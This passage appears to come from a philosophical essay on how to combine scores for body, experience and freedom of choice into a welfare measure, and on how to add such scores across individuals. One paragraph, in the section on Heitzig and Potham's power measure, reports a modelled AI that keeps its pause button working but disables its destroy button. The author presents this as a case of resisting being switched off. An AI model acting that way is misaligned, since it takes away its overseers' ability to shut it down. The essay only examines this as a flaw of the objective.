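| Delaying every goal equally never changes a ranking. | The transformation must be a power greater than 1 |
| If two situations are unrelated, their powers add up. | Take the logarithm of the total |

The last assumption is intuitively appealing. If you can choose between two dinners and, separately, between two films, you have 1 bit of choice from each. Together they allow four combinations, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the sum of the two. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". The additivity axiom gives a reason for it. It also makes intervals on the C scale meaningful, since each doubling of the number of goals you can achieve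 with certainty adds one bit.

Other parts of the measure are still a matter of convenience. The axioms for attaining a single goal allow many ways to treat delay, and Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest. The axioms also allow any exponent greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four possible outcomes, complete control then scores 2 bits and pure chance scores −2. This symmetry hardly shows that freedom works this way. The person with eight uncertain goals has 1 bit with an exponent of 2, but would have 1.5 bits with an exponent of 1.5 and none with an exponent of 3.

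The negative scores are odd too. If the only possible outcomes are execution and three kinds of release, a prisoner who is certain to be executed has a score of 0 bits, while one who faces a fair draw among the four has −2. Neither has any control, and nearly everyone would prefer the draw. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure also includes the power people would have later, which could favour the draw, but the score for the present moment is still higher for certain execution.

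A bigger problem is the first assumption, which makes every goal count equally. Being able to vote adds as much as being able to wear green socks. Heitzig and Potham chose this because people's real goals change and a program may guess them wrongly. But the result then depends on how finely the goals are divided. If the list has one entry for "has a job" and fifty for different colours of sock, the program will give socks far more weight than jobs. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this risk and suggest making each possible state of the world a goal. In the 2025 version, they had pointed out that such goals work poorly when the model of the world becomes more detailed. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. That would stop socks from getting too much weight, but the program would again need to learn what people want.

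### Power across several people

Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of several people into one score:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum runs over everyone, and ξ controls how strongly the formula favours people with little power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, P is −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, the total is still 2 bits, but P falls to −log₂(0.25 + 1) ≈ −0.32.

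The exponential form follows from further axioms, including that adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change the score, and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it. The axioms don't determine ξ. If ξ is 2, no amount of extra power for three people with 1 bit each can make up for taking another person's last bit of choice. If ξ is 3, the same is true for up to seven people. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it as a way to protect minimal individual rights.

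More strangely, the formula counts a birth as a loss unless it increases other people's power enough to compensate. Each new person adds a positive amount to the sum, which lowers P. For two people with 1 bit each, P is 0, and adding a third who is just as free lowers it to −0.58. Heitzig and Potham expect problems about population size to arise, as they do for theories of welfare.

They aim to give an AI system an objective, and some of the likely results are attractive. For example, if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the program should ask for confirmation once before it acts. But a program that maximises human power may also remove a human choice. In another of their models, a person can pause the program or destroy it. Under most of the conditions they examined, the program leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the program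 would permanently remove the options it helps to provide. This protects human power according to the measure, but many people would see it as a machine preventing them from switching it off.

### Is choice good in itself?

Basteck and Lojkine mention the slave of a benevolent master, who may be very well off but have no power. If choice matters only for what it brings, this slave lacks nothing so long as the master stays benevolent. Anyone who thinks something is still missing is giving choice some value of its own.

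Risk can explain part of the reaction, since masters change their minds and a slave who wants something else next year may not get it. Basteck and Lojkine prove a result that fits this explanation. They consider procedures for making group decisions in which nobody gains by lying about their preferences and any outcome could be a person's favourite. One such procedure is at least as good as another for everybody, whatever their tastes, and sometimes better for somebody, exactly when it gives everybody at least as large a menu and somebody a larger one. Someone with a smaller menu can therefore be just as well off in a single case, but not across all the tastes people might have.

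Others think choice matters for more than getting what one wants. John Stuart Mill argued that it has other benefits, because choosing develops a person's faculties and free choice makes a society more diverse. For Nozick, people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan of their own. Perrier (2026) similarly claims in *Post-AGI Economies* that satisfying a desire somebody else manipulated you into having adds less to your welfare than satisfying one you formed yourself, and that people also value autonomy for its own sake. Autonomy may also matter as a right or, as MedEthEx treats it, as a duty owed to a patient. In that case it may not belong in a welfare score.

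Anyone who gives choice its own value has to decide how much. The survey describes one rule that always puts the number of options first, so two awful meals beat one superb meal, and another that uses the number of options only to break ties. Dutta and Sen studied a compromise that resembles two terms of the additive model. It multiplies the rank of the best option by one weight and the number of options by another, then adds the results. Suppose ten possible meals are ranked from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). If both weights are 1, a menu with only the best meal gets 10 + 1 = 11, while a menu of five meals, the best of which ranks 8, gets 8 + 5 = 13. If the weight on rank is 3 instead, the single meal wins by 31 to 29.

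St. Jules doubts that choice-based preferences matter much in themselves. These preferences are what someone chooses or would choose, apart from any feeling or belief behind the choice. St. Jules considers people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralyzed. They may suffer as intensely as anyone else and care as much about their families. If their choices mattered in their own right, we would have to say either that less was at stake for them or that what counts is what they would choose if they could move. It seems simpler to say that their feelings and judgments matter, and that choices normally result from them.

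I think this argument is right about moral status but doesn't refute Sen's view. A person with locked-in syndrome matters as much as anyone else, so a low C should never reduce how much she counts. But she has lost a great deal, including the ability to decide how to spend a day. Sen can say that having options is good for her without saying that every choice creates value.

### Beings that choose but feel nothing

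Suppose a computer program has no body and no feelings but can reliably pursue a wide range of goals. With a C of 9 and the earlier weights, it scores 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, the same as the patient who woke from her operation in pain. A positive score makes sense here only if a being can have welfare without feeling anything.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that an AI program can have welfare. Their main examples are language agents, programs that use a language model to store memories, make plans and carry them out. They argue that, on several leading theories of mind, such a program has real beliefs and desires, because it has states that guide its behaviour as our beliefs and desires guide ours. If a desire theory of welfare is correct, the program is better off when its desires are satisfied.

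They also challenge the idea that welfare requires consciousness. On a desire theory, something can be good for you even if you never experience it, such as the success of a project you care about after you have lost touch with it. Knowledge and friendship, which appear on many objective lists, are not just experiences either. If these goods needn't be felt, it is unclear why only beings with feelings can have them. Suppose a being has projects and knowledge but no consciousness, and we give it one permanent experience of a blank white wall. If welfare requires consciousness, all the being's satisfied desires suddenly start to benefit it. That is hard to believe, since the experience has nothing to do with those desires.

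The best reply for someone who thinks welfare requires consciousness is that a being must experience things as good, bad or worth pursuing, so seeing a white wall would make no difference. The philosopher Chris Heathwood supports this with the example of a being that wins at chess but has no enthusiasm for winning and doesn't mind losing. It has a goal in the sense that its behaviour aims at winning, but it seems to get nothing out of success, much as a chess computer gets nothing out of checkmate. On Heathwood's view, satisfying a desire benefits someone only if the object of the desire really attracts them.

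Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a full desire involves more than a disposition to win, such as plans and judgments about what is important, and that a language agent may have these too. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines Vulcans who are conscious and have serious aims, but feel no pleasure or pain. Many people think it would still be wrong to kill one for convenience. St. Jules agrees that the Vulcans matter, because the Vulcans believe that some things are worth doing, but would exclude a being with no capacity for consciousness. The Vulcans are evidence against requiring pleasure or pain, but they don't show that an unconscious program has welfare, because they are conscious.

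Neither side has a decisive argument. The white wall example makes a bare consciousness requirement look arbitrary, but a more demanding consciousness requirement avoids that problem, and I find it more plausible than the idea that a chess program could be harmed by losing. In a model of an economy with advanced AI, Perrier separates the question of whether a system can make decisions from the question of whether it has welfare. Being able to make decisions doesn't automatically give a system welfare, and someone must decide which entities have welfare before the calculation starts.

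The additive model needs a similar decision about whether welfare requires consciousness, because the answer affects more than E. Suppose the program has a 10% chance of being conscious. If welfare requires consciousness, that probability should apply to the whole score, reducing 1.8 to an expected 0.18. If it doesn't, the program keeps the full 1.8 for its choices, even if it certainly feels nothing.

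## Combining the three features into one score

If a being must be conscious to have welfare, its scores for body and choice should count only when it has experience, so the three scores can't simply be added. The additive model gave the permanently unconscious woman 2.4 because it still counted her healthy body. Multiplying by the experience score would correct this but cause problems elsewhere. Every way of combining the three scores assumes something about how the features affect one another's value.

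### When the features can be added

Adding makes sense only if the trade-off between any two features doesn't depend on the level of the third. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, give the exact condition, from a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1959. Take any group of features, such as body and experience, and rank all the combinations of scores they could have. The ranking must stay the same whatever score the remaining feature has. If this holds for every group, and only then, there are functions f, g and h such that a better combination always gets a higher total:

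v(B, E, C) = f(B) + g(E) + h(C)

The additive model goes further and makes all three functions straight lines, so that every step on a scale is worth the same.

No sum of the three scores, however they are weighted or rescaled, can represent a preference between body and experience that reverses when a person loses her freedom. Suppose Jill is a dancer. While she is free, she would rather have a body score of 8 and an experience score of 6 than the reverse, because a fit body lets her dance. In a prison cell she can't dance, so she would rather have 6 for body and 8 for experience. If the total is f(body) + g(experience) + h(choice), her choice score is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. Her preference while free then requires f(8) + g(6) to be greater than f(6) + g(8), but her preference in prison requires it to be smaller, so no f, g and h can represent both.

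Engel and Wellman give the example of a company buying hard drives. Fast access matters more on a large drive, and a strong warranty can make up for poor reliability. They repeat an older judgement that Debreu's condition rarely holds in practice, and they propose giving some groups of features a joint term. Jill's preferences would fit f(B, C) + g(E), which treats body and choice together. This requires finding more numbers. If each score is a whole number from 0 to 10, the simple sum needs 33 values, the version with a joint term needs 132, and a full table of every combination needs 1,331. In simulated auctions, letting traders express such interactions usually produced more total benefit than making them use sums.

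Addition also restricts how people may feel about risk. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) uses health and wealth as an example. One coin toss gives you both or neither, and another gives you health on heads and wealth on tails. Each offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so an additive utility must rank them equally. But someone who thinks wealth is more useful to a healthy person will prefer the first toss, and someone who dreads having neither will prefer the second.

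Philosophers have a similar dispute about value itself. G. E. Moore warned in 1903 that the value of some wholes, which he called organic unities, differs from the sum of the values of their parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday analogies, such as a knife and fork that are much more useful together than apart. Wolfgang Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, but he applies it only to what has value for its own sake, such as freedom from pain. This somewhat weakens the cutlery example, since nobody values a fork for its own sake.

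It also suggests a reply about Jill. Perhaps a healthy body is just as good in itself in prison, and only its usefulness has changed. The additive model could then be correct about final value, but its B would have to exclude the body's usefulness. Jill's preferences would not show how large B is, because they reflect both the body's value in itself and its usefulness.

The dispute affects how we can argue about the features. A common method, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls a contrast argument, compares two cases that differ in only one respect and infers how much that respect matters in general. We argued this way about the man who never noticed that one of his kidneys had failed. His lower B seemed to make his life no worse, which suggested that B has no value of its own. If value isn't additive, this inference fails, because B might contribute nothing in his situation and a lot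 in others.

### What a weight means

We can't say whether experience is more important than choice until we know what the top and bottom of each scale stand for. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) defines a feature's weight in an additive utility as the value of having that feature at its best level minus the value of having it at its worst, with everything else held fixed. The weight therefore has to change if the end points do.

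For example, suppose B comes from the EQ-5D health questionnaire, with 0 for being dead and 10 for full health. A treatment that improves someone's EQ-5D value from 0.7 to 0.9 raises B by 2 points, and with wB at 0.3 it raises V by 0.6. If 0 instead stands for the worst state in the current UK value set, which is −0.567, the scale covers a wider range, so the same treatment raises B by only 1.28 points and V by 0.38. wB would have to rise to 0.47 for the treatment to have the same effect on V as before. A weight of 0.3 for health is therefore meaningful only if the scale is also specified.

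*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes how to find the scores and weights by asking people about gambles. The first set of questions deals with one feature at a time and produces a separate scale for each. A person might compare being free to choose her home but not her job with a gamble between complete freedom and none. If she finds them equally good when the gamble has a 60% chance of complete freedom, that level of freedom scores 0.6. The weights come only from a second set of questions, which compares the best and worst levels of different features. For instance, she might be asked whether she would rather go from the worst body to the best or from no freedom to complete freedom.

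The questions about one feature work only if her answers don't depend on her health or her mood, a condition decision theorists call utility independence. It concerns gambles on a single feature, whereas Debreu's condition concerns rankings of outcomes that are certain. The questions also require a clear idea of the feature's best possible level, which is easy enough to define for health but hard for choice. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, for instance, has no natural maximum.

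### Averages, minimums and multipliers

Let X be a slave with a benevolent master, in good health and good spirits but with almost no freedom. On scales from 0 to 1, X has scores of 0.9 for body, 0.9 for experience and 0.1 for choice. Y is moderately healthy, moderately happy and moderately free, with 0.6 for each. With equal weights, the common ways of combining the scores give these results:

| Method | X | Y |
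|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Halfway between the minimum and the arithmetic mean | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the square roots | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Arithmetic mean minus a penalty for unevenness | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Experience times the mean of body and choice | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. Both belong to one family:

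M = (wB·Bᵖ + wE·Eᵖ + wC·Cᵖ)^(1/p)

Here the weights add up to 1. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest of the three scores. So p controls compensation, which is how far a gain in one feature can offset a loss in another. *Evolution of global inequality in well-being* (Decancq and Jordá, 2024) uses an equivalent formula to combine income, health and education. Decancq and Jordá note that the United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. A 1% fall in one of the index's three components now cancels out a 1% rise in another.

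X's lead under addition depends on the weights. If choice has weight w and the other two features share the rest equally, X scores 0.9 − 0.8w and Y always scores 0.6, so Y overtakes X once w exceeds 0.375. Under the geometric mean, Y overtakes X at about 0.18. With the weights from the first example (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2), X scores 0.74 to Y's 0.60 if we add, and 0.58 to Y's 0.60 if we multiply.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores, but its logarithm is a weighted sum of their logarithms. As long as all the scores are positive, it therefore satisfies Debreu's condition and can't represent Jill's preferences any better than the arithmetic mean can. Low scores count for more, but the features still don't interact.

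The geometric mean also needs better measurements. Suppose we decide that the zero for choice was too high and add 0.5 to everyone's choice score. Under the arithmetic mean, X and Y both gain 0.17, so X stays ahead by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, X now scores higher than Y, 0.79 to 0.73, although neither life has changed. The geometric mean therefore needs a true zero for every feature, which surveys of happiness don't supply. Its advantage is that the choice of units doesn't matter, because multiplying everyone's choice score by ten multiplies every result by the same factor.

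The geometric mean and the minimum both give a newborn baby a total of about zero, however healthy and contented she is, because her choice score is about zero. People who use the minimum often cite Liebig's law, which says that the scarcest nutrient limits how much a crop can grow. That makes sense for wheat, which can't use extra nitrogen if it has no phosphorus, but if X falls ill and his body score drops from 0.9 to 0.3, his minimum is still 0.1, so this measure doesn't count his illness as a loss.

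The square roots in the table are a milder way to make low scores matter more. They build in diminishing returns, so a rise in choice from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more value than a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The result is still a sum of the kind that Debreu's theorem allows. If the only objection to the additive model is that it ignores diminishing returns, rescaling the features before adding them is enough to meet it.

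The penalty for unevenness comes from the Adjusted Mazziotta-Pareto Index, used in Italy's official well-being statistics. The index multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, then subtracts the result. For X, the penalty is 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.22. Unevenness is plausibly bad for a country, because neglecting schools may eventually damage the economy. It is less clear why unevenness would make a person's life worse, apart from the low scores themselves.

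With a threshold, a high score on one feature can't make up for a score on another that falls below a set level. The European Union's measure of poverty and social exclusion counts a household as at risk if it falls into any one of three categories, however well it does otherwise. If we disqualified any life that scored below 0.2 on any feature, X would fail however much pleasure he felt. Side constraints, which forbid certain ways of treating people whatever the benefits, work similarly for actions. The drawback of a threshold is that a rise in choice from 0.19 to 0.21 matters more than any rise from 0.21 to 1.

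Using experience as a multiplier gives the unconscious woman a score of zero, which fits the view that welfare requires consciousness. The United Nations similarly multiplies a country's Human Development Index by 1 minus an index of its pressure on the planet. But the multiplier ranks X above Y again, and it gives the wrong result when experience is negative. A patient in pain with an experience score of −0.5 and scores of 0.2 for body and choice gets −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. If a doctor repairs her body, raising B to 0.8, but the pain continues, her score falls to −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 even though her body has improved.

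It is better to multiply the whole sum by the probability that the being is conscious, as in the example of the computer program. This gives the unconscious woman a score of zero without lowering the patient's score when she recovers, because the pleasantness of experience remains one of the terms in the sum.

### The 2026 review of well-being indices

Statisticians face the same choices when they build an index of how well countries are doing. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (July 2026), da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues compared 13 methods against nine conditions that they think an index of sustainable and inclusive well-being should meet, and found that no method meets all nine.

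Some of the conditions matter only for countries, such as the requirement that one country shouldn't do well by damaging another. Others also apply to a single being: gains in one area shouldn't fully make up for losses elsewhere, uneven results should lower the score, the method should allow for diminishing returns, and it should respect minimum levels of basic needs. The arithmetic mean fails all four, partly because da Silva Vieira and colleagues took the conditions from theories that say human needs can't easily replace one another. A hedonist, who thinks a loss of freedom matters only for its effect on pleasure and pain, would reject some of the conditions.

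They also tried the methods on invented data for ten countries. Country C has good incomes, health and education but scores zero on both environmental measures. Country I has perfect environmental scores and zero on everything else.

| Method | Rank of C | Rank of I |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 8 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean, extra weight on carbon emissions | 10 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | 9 | 9 |
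| Most favourable weights for each country, within limits | 10 | 4 |
| Principal component analysis | 1 | 10 |
| Ranges of weights with an environmental minimum | excluded | 8 or 9 |

Three countries with more even scores moved by no more than two places across all the methods. The choice of formula matters a great deal when scores are uneven, as they would be for many of the beings that a moral formula would have to rate. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may have a clear mind and almost no ability to act, and a computer program may have many options and no feelings.

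Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise against using an arithmetic mean on its own and recommend combining methods, for example by adjusting the scales for diminishing returns and then setting minimum levels. But the full compensation that an arithmetic mean allows has defenders. An audit in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) found that switching to a geometric mean would change the ranks of some middle-ranked countries, but still described the arithmetic mean as vital for a field at an early stage. The geometric mean penalises zeros heavily, so it would hide most of the difference between a country that has made a start in some areas and one that has done nothing.

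### Where the weights come from

Index designers often choose the weights themselves. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* uses 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for its three pillars. Even the equal weights in the Human Development Index depend on how its designers divided up the subject.

A combined score depends on how much weight each feature gets, as the EQ-HWB-9, a health and well-being questionnaire, shows. Its nine questions include some about the body, such as mobility and pain, some about feelings, such as anxiety and loneliness, and one about control over one's life. *EQ Health and Wellbeing EQ-HWB*, a study of British respondents, scored each answer from 1 to 5 and added up the scores. This makes control worth a ninth of the total range, because only one question is about it. *Are the EQ-5D-5L and EQ-HWB-9 valid instruments for measuring informal carer outcomes* instead scored the nine questions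 with values from a UK pilot study, so the two methods can rank the same answers differently.

Such values usually come from surveys in which people choose between descriptions of different lives. Researchers infer the weights from these choices, much as they inferred the utilities of chatbots from choices between conversations. This method has some democratic appeal, but the weights depend on which other attributes are in the survey. *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* added further attributes, including vision, to the EQ-HWB-9. Control ranked near the bottom in importance, but had ranked between third and fifth in earlier surveys. Anxiety, which had ranked last in the earlier surveys, was among the most important attributes for British respondents in the new one. An estimate of wC could therefore be high or low depending on whether the survey also included vision.

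Instead of asking people for their priorities, researchers can use regression to measure how strongly health, income and other conditions predict life satisfaction, then use the results as weights. This can reveal diminishing returns, but it makes life satisfaction the only thing that ultimately counts. In the additive model, wB would then measure how much health improves experience, which E already includes. Principal component analysis can also set the weights. It gives the most weight to whatever varies most among the countries and may give a negative weight to something good, which is how country C came first with no environmental score.

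The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lets visitors to its Better Life Index website choose their own weights for 11 aspects of life. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, used a computer to search for the weights that would rank each country as high as possible. In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first. Unless there were ties, at most 11 of them could do so by leading on a single aspect, so at least eight needed a mixture. Many of the winning combinations gave several aspects no weight, which partly defeats the purpose of measuring all 11. The other 17 countries could not come first under any weights.

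Other rankings are much steadier. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Switching to equal weights left its ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old order and the new. But the change was small, since it lowered the two largest weights only from 20% to 16.7%. The *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (2026), which covers 24 countries, tested a larger change. Doubling the weight of one of its three parts relative to the others, which raised its share of the total from a third to half, moved Nigeria by nine places. The overall correlation was still 0.914, so a ranking can look stable overall even when one country moves a lot. Changing how the researchers scaled the data moved no country by more than four places.

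Lorenz and colleagues cite the OECD's own handbook on such indices for the point that choosing weights is essentially a value judgement, whatever the method. Surveys and statistics can inform that judgement, but someone still has to decide that the weights should reflect what people prefer or what predicts their satisfaction.

### Learning the weights from cases: MedEthEx

One could also start with clear moral verdicts and look for weights that reproduce them. Anderson and colleagues tried something like this with MedEthEx, the program they wrote after giving up on JEREMY. They followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so they wanted a program to learn one.

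MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends, and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty. For avoiding harm, the scores run from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent such harm. The scores for doing good have the same range. For autonomy, trying again scores −1, accepting a decision that isn't fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. A decision isn't fully autonomous if, for example, it rests on a misunderstanding or an irrational fear.

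These scores allow 18 possible cases, and the program trained on four. The correct answers came from the work of two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade him scores 2, 2 and −1, and accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and 2. Accepting is the correct action, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting, which gives −4, −4 and 3. The table shows these differences for all four cases.

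| What the patient refuses, and why | Correct action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
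| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Anderson and colleagues said that linear weights can't express how these duties are related. For the scores in the table, this is easy to prove. Let h, g and a be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The right action must always get the higher total, so each weighted difference must be greater than zero:

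Antibiotic: −4h − 4g + 3a > 0

Symptom medicine: −2g + 2a > 0

Chemotherapy: 2h + 2g − 2a > 0

Surgery: 4g − 2a > 0

Adding the antibiotic line to twice the chemotherapy line cancels h and g and leaves −a > 0, so a, the weight for autonomy, must be negative. Adding twice the symptom-medicine line to the surgery line leaves 2a > 0, so a must be positive. It can't be both, so no linear weights fit all four lines.

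MedEthEx therefore learned rules instead of weights. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for conditions that are true of all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The incorrect examples were the same four cases with the actions swapped. One resulting condition makes an action preferable if it is at least 1 point better at avoiding harm and no more than 2 points worse for autonomy, regardless of how much good it does. Together, the conditions mean the worker should try again when the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal.

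This is a sensible rule, and four cases were enough to produce it. But the proof depends on the scores as well as the weights. On the original scale, respecting a fully autonomous decision is only one point better than respecting a partly autonomous one. Suppose we score trying again as 0, accepting a partly autonomous refusal as 3 and accepting a fully autonomous one as 13. If avoiding harm has a weight of 2 and the other duties have weights of 1, the totals are:

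Antibiotic: −8 − 4 + 13 = 1

Symptom medicine: 0 − 2 + 3 = 1

Chemotherapy: 4 + 2 − 3 = 3

Surgery: 0 + 4 − 3 = 1

All four are above zero, so an additive model fits. It also agrees with MedEthEx's rule in the other 14 cases. The model gives harm the larger weight, so it preserves the conclusion Anderson and colleagues drew from their rule that causing or allowing harm is worse than failing to do good.

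Much of the moral judgment is built into the new scores, though. In this dilemma, the other two duties can add up to at most 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 points against accepting a refusal. A fully autonomous refusal is worth 13, so it always outweighs them. The sum therefore acts as a threshold, but only while the other scales stay as they are. If we added a third, more serious level of harm, worth 2 × 6 = 12 points, a large benefit would bring the total to 16, and the program would start challenging fully autonomous decisions. The additive model can reproduce the ethicists' verdicts here, but only because someone who already knew them could adjust the scale to match.

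A later program, METHAD, learned its weights from a larger set of cases. Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *METHAD*, describe a network of weighted links in which facts about a patient feed into principles such as autonomy, which feed into a recommendation. At every step, the program adds up the weighted inputs to each point in the network and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, so the result is not a simple sum. To find the weights, the program generated random guesses, kept those that came closest to the answers of human ethicists, and combined and altered them over many rounds.

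METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of its training cases and 75% of the test cases. There were only 69 cases in all, so some of the weights probably fit peculiarities of the training set. Meier and colleagues think hundreds more cases would help. They also note that the verdicts of ethics committees aren't objectively correct, so even a perfect fit would show only what a committee would probably recommend.

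## Adding scores across many individuals

Once every being has a score, a program has to combine the scores of everyone an action affects. Bentham added them up, and so does JEREMY. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians said very little to justify this step. Someone could agree that only welfare matters and still care more about the lowest scores than about the total.

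### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns prospects, which are possible outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory too.
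3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.)

Expected utility theory holds that we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect always has the higher average when we weight each utility by its probability. We can find these numbers with gambles, as with the scores for freedom of choice, and set each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0.

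From these premises it follows that moral value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why without much mathematics. Let V be 1 if Ann and Bob both get their best outcomes and 0 if both get their worst. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them a decent job and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the second, one of them gets the job and the other gets the worst outcome, and the coin decides who. Each person has a 50% chance of a job either way, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. Their average values must match:

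½ V(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(Ann only) + ½ V(Bob only)

So V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only). While Bob's outcome stays fixed, the moral ranking has to follow Ann's, which makes V(Ann only) a constant multiple of her utility. The same goes for Bob, and the result is

V = a × Ann's utility + b × Bob's utility

Anyone who cares about equality may reject the step with the coins, because the first toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second never does. The toss for health and wealth in the previous section raised the same issue within one life. Harsanyi can reply that neither Ann nor Bob has any reason of their own to prefer the first toss. That reply doesn't work for health and wealth, because a single person who gets both may benefit from the combination. The theorem therefore supports adding across people much better than it supports adding B, E and C.

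The third premise doesn't have to hold exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows it to fail by up to a fixed amount and proves that the moral score then stays within half that amount of some weighted sum. If the premise fails by at most 0.1, the score differs from that sum by at most 0.05.

### The weights and the scales

The theorem doesn't determine the weights a and b. Suppose that giving Ann her best outcome and Bob his worst is as good as a 70% chance that both get their best and a 30% chance that both get their worst. Then a is 0.7 and b is 0.3. If Ann's utility is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.5, V is (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.57. But the 70% is a moral judgment about Ann and Bob. Someone who favoured Bob could satisfy all three premises with the weights reversed.

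Setting the weights equal is also not enough to make them fair. The unit of a utility scale is as arbitrary as the unit of a learning agent's rewards, so equal weights are meaningful only if the scales share a unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make equal weights meaningful by adding a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle requires comparing different people's levels of well-being, and happiness surveys only partly support such comparisons.

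Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem needs such comparisons. Nebel's *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that it doesn't, because the weights carry units of their own. Similarly, a shop can add flour and milk on one bill using a price per kilogram and a price per litre, without knowing how many kilograms of flour equal a litre of milk. Weights with units make the formula coherent, but a programmer would still need a number for each weight.

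### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Harsanyi adds up numbers that describe how to rank gambles, whereas utilitarians add up welfare, and Sen complained that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, two people could have 5 units of welfare each, or one could have 10 and the other none. Total welfare is the same either way. But if utility is the square root of welfare, the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the equal outcome. How utility relates to welfare depends on how good gambles are for a person. If 5 units for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing, utility rises in proportion to welfare and the theorem leads to a sum of welfare. If the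 certain 5 is better, the theorem leads to a rule that favours people who are worse off.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether welfare has a definite size before we choose a way to measure it. She compares this to asking whether one box is twice as big as another, which could mean twice as long on each side or twice the volume. She thinks earlier utilitarians hadn't settled what "twice as much welfare" meant, and Harsanyi was entitled to define it using gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen differently. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by adding up welfare, and assume that this observer can extend the ranking to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's premises. They prove that anyone else who obeys the premises must use a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers. Someone who shares Sen's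 doubts could question whether the ranking can be extended this way, and the proof doesn't show that the weights must be equal.

Sen's objection applies more strongly to the additive model than to Harsanyi, because the model's scores for people come from questionnaires and the other measures of B, E and C, not from gambles. Harsanyi's theorem justifies adding these scores only if getting a V of 5 for sure is as good for someone as an even chance of 0 or 10, and nothing in the model guarantees that.

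### Priority to the worse off

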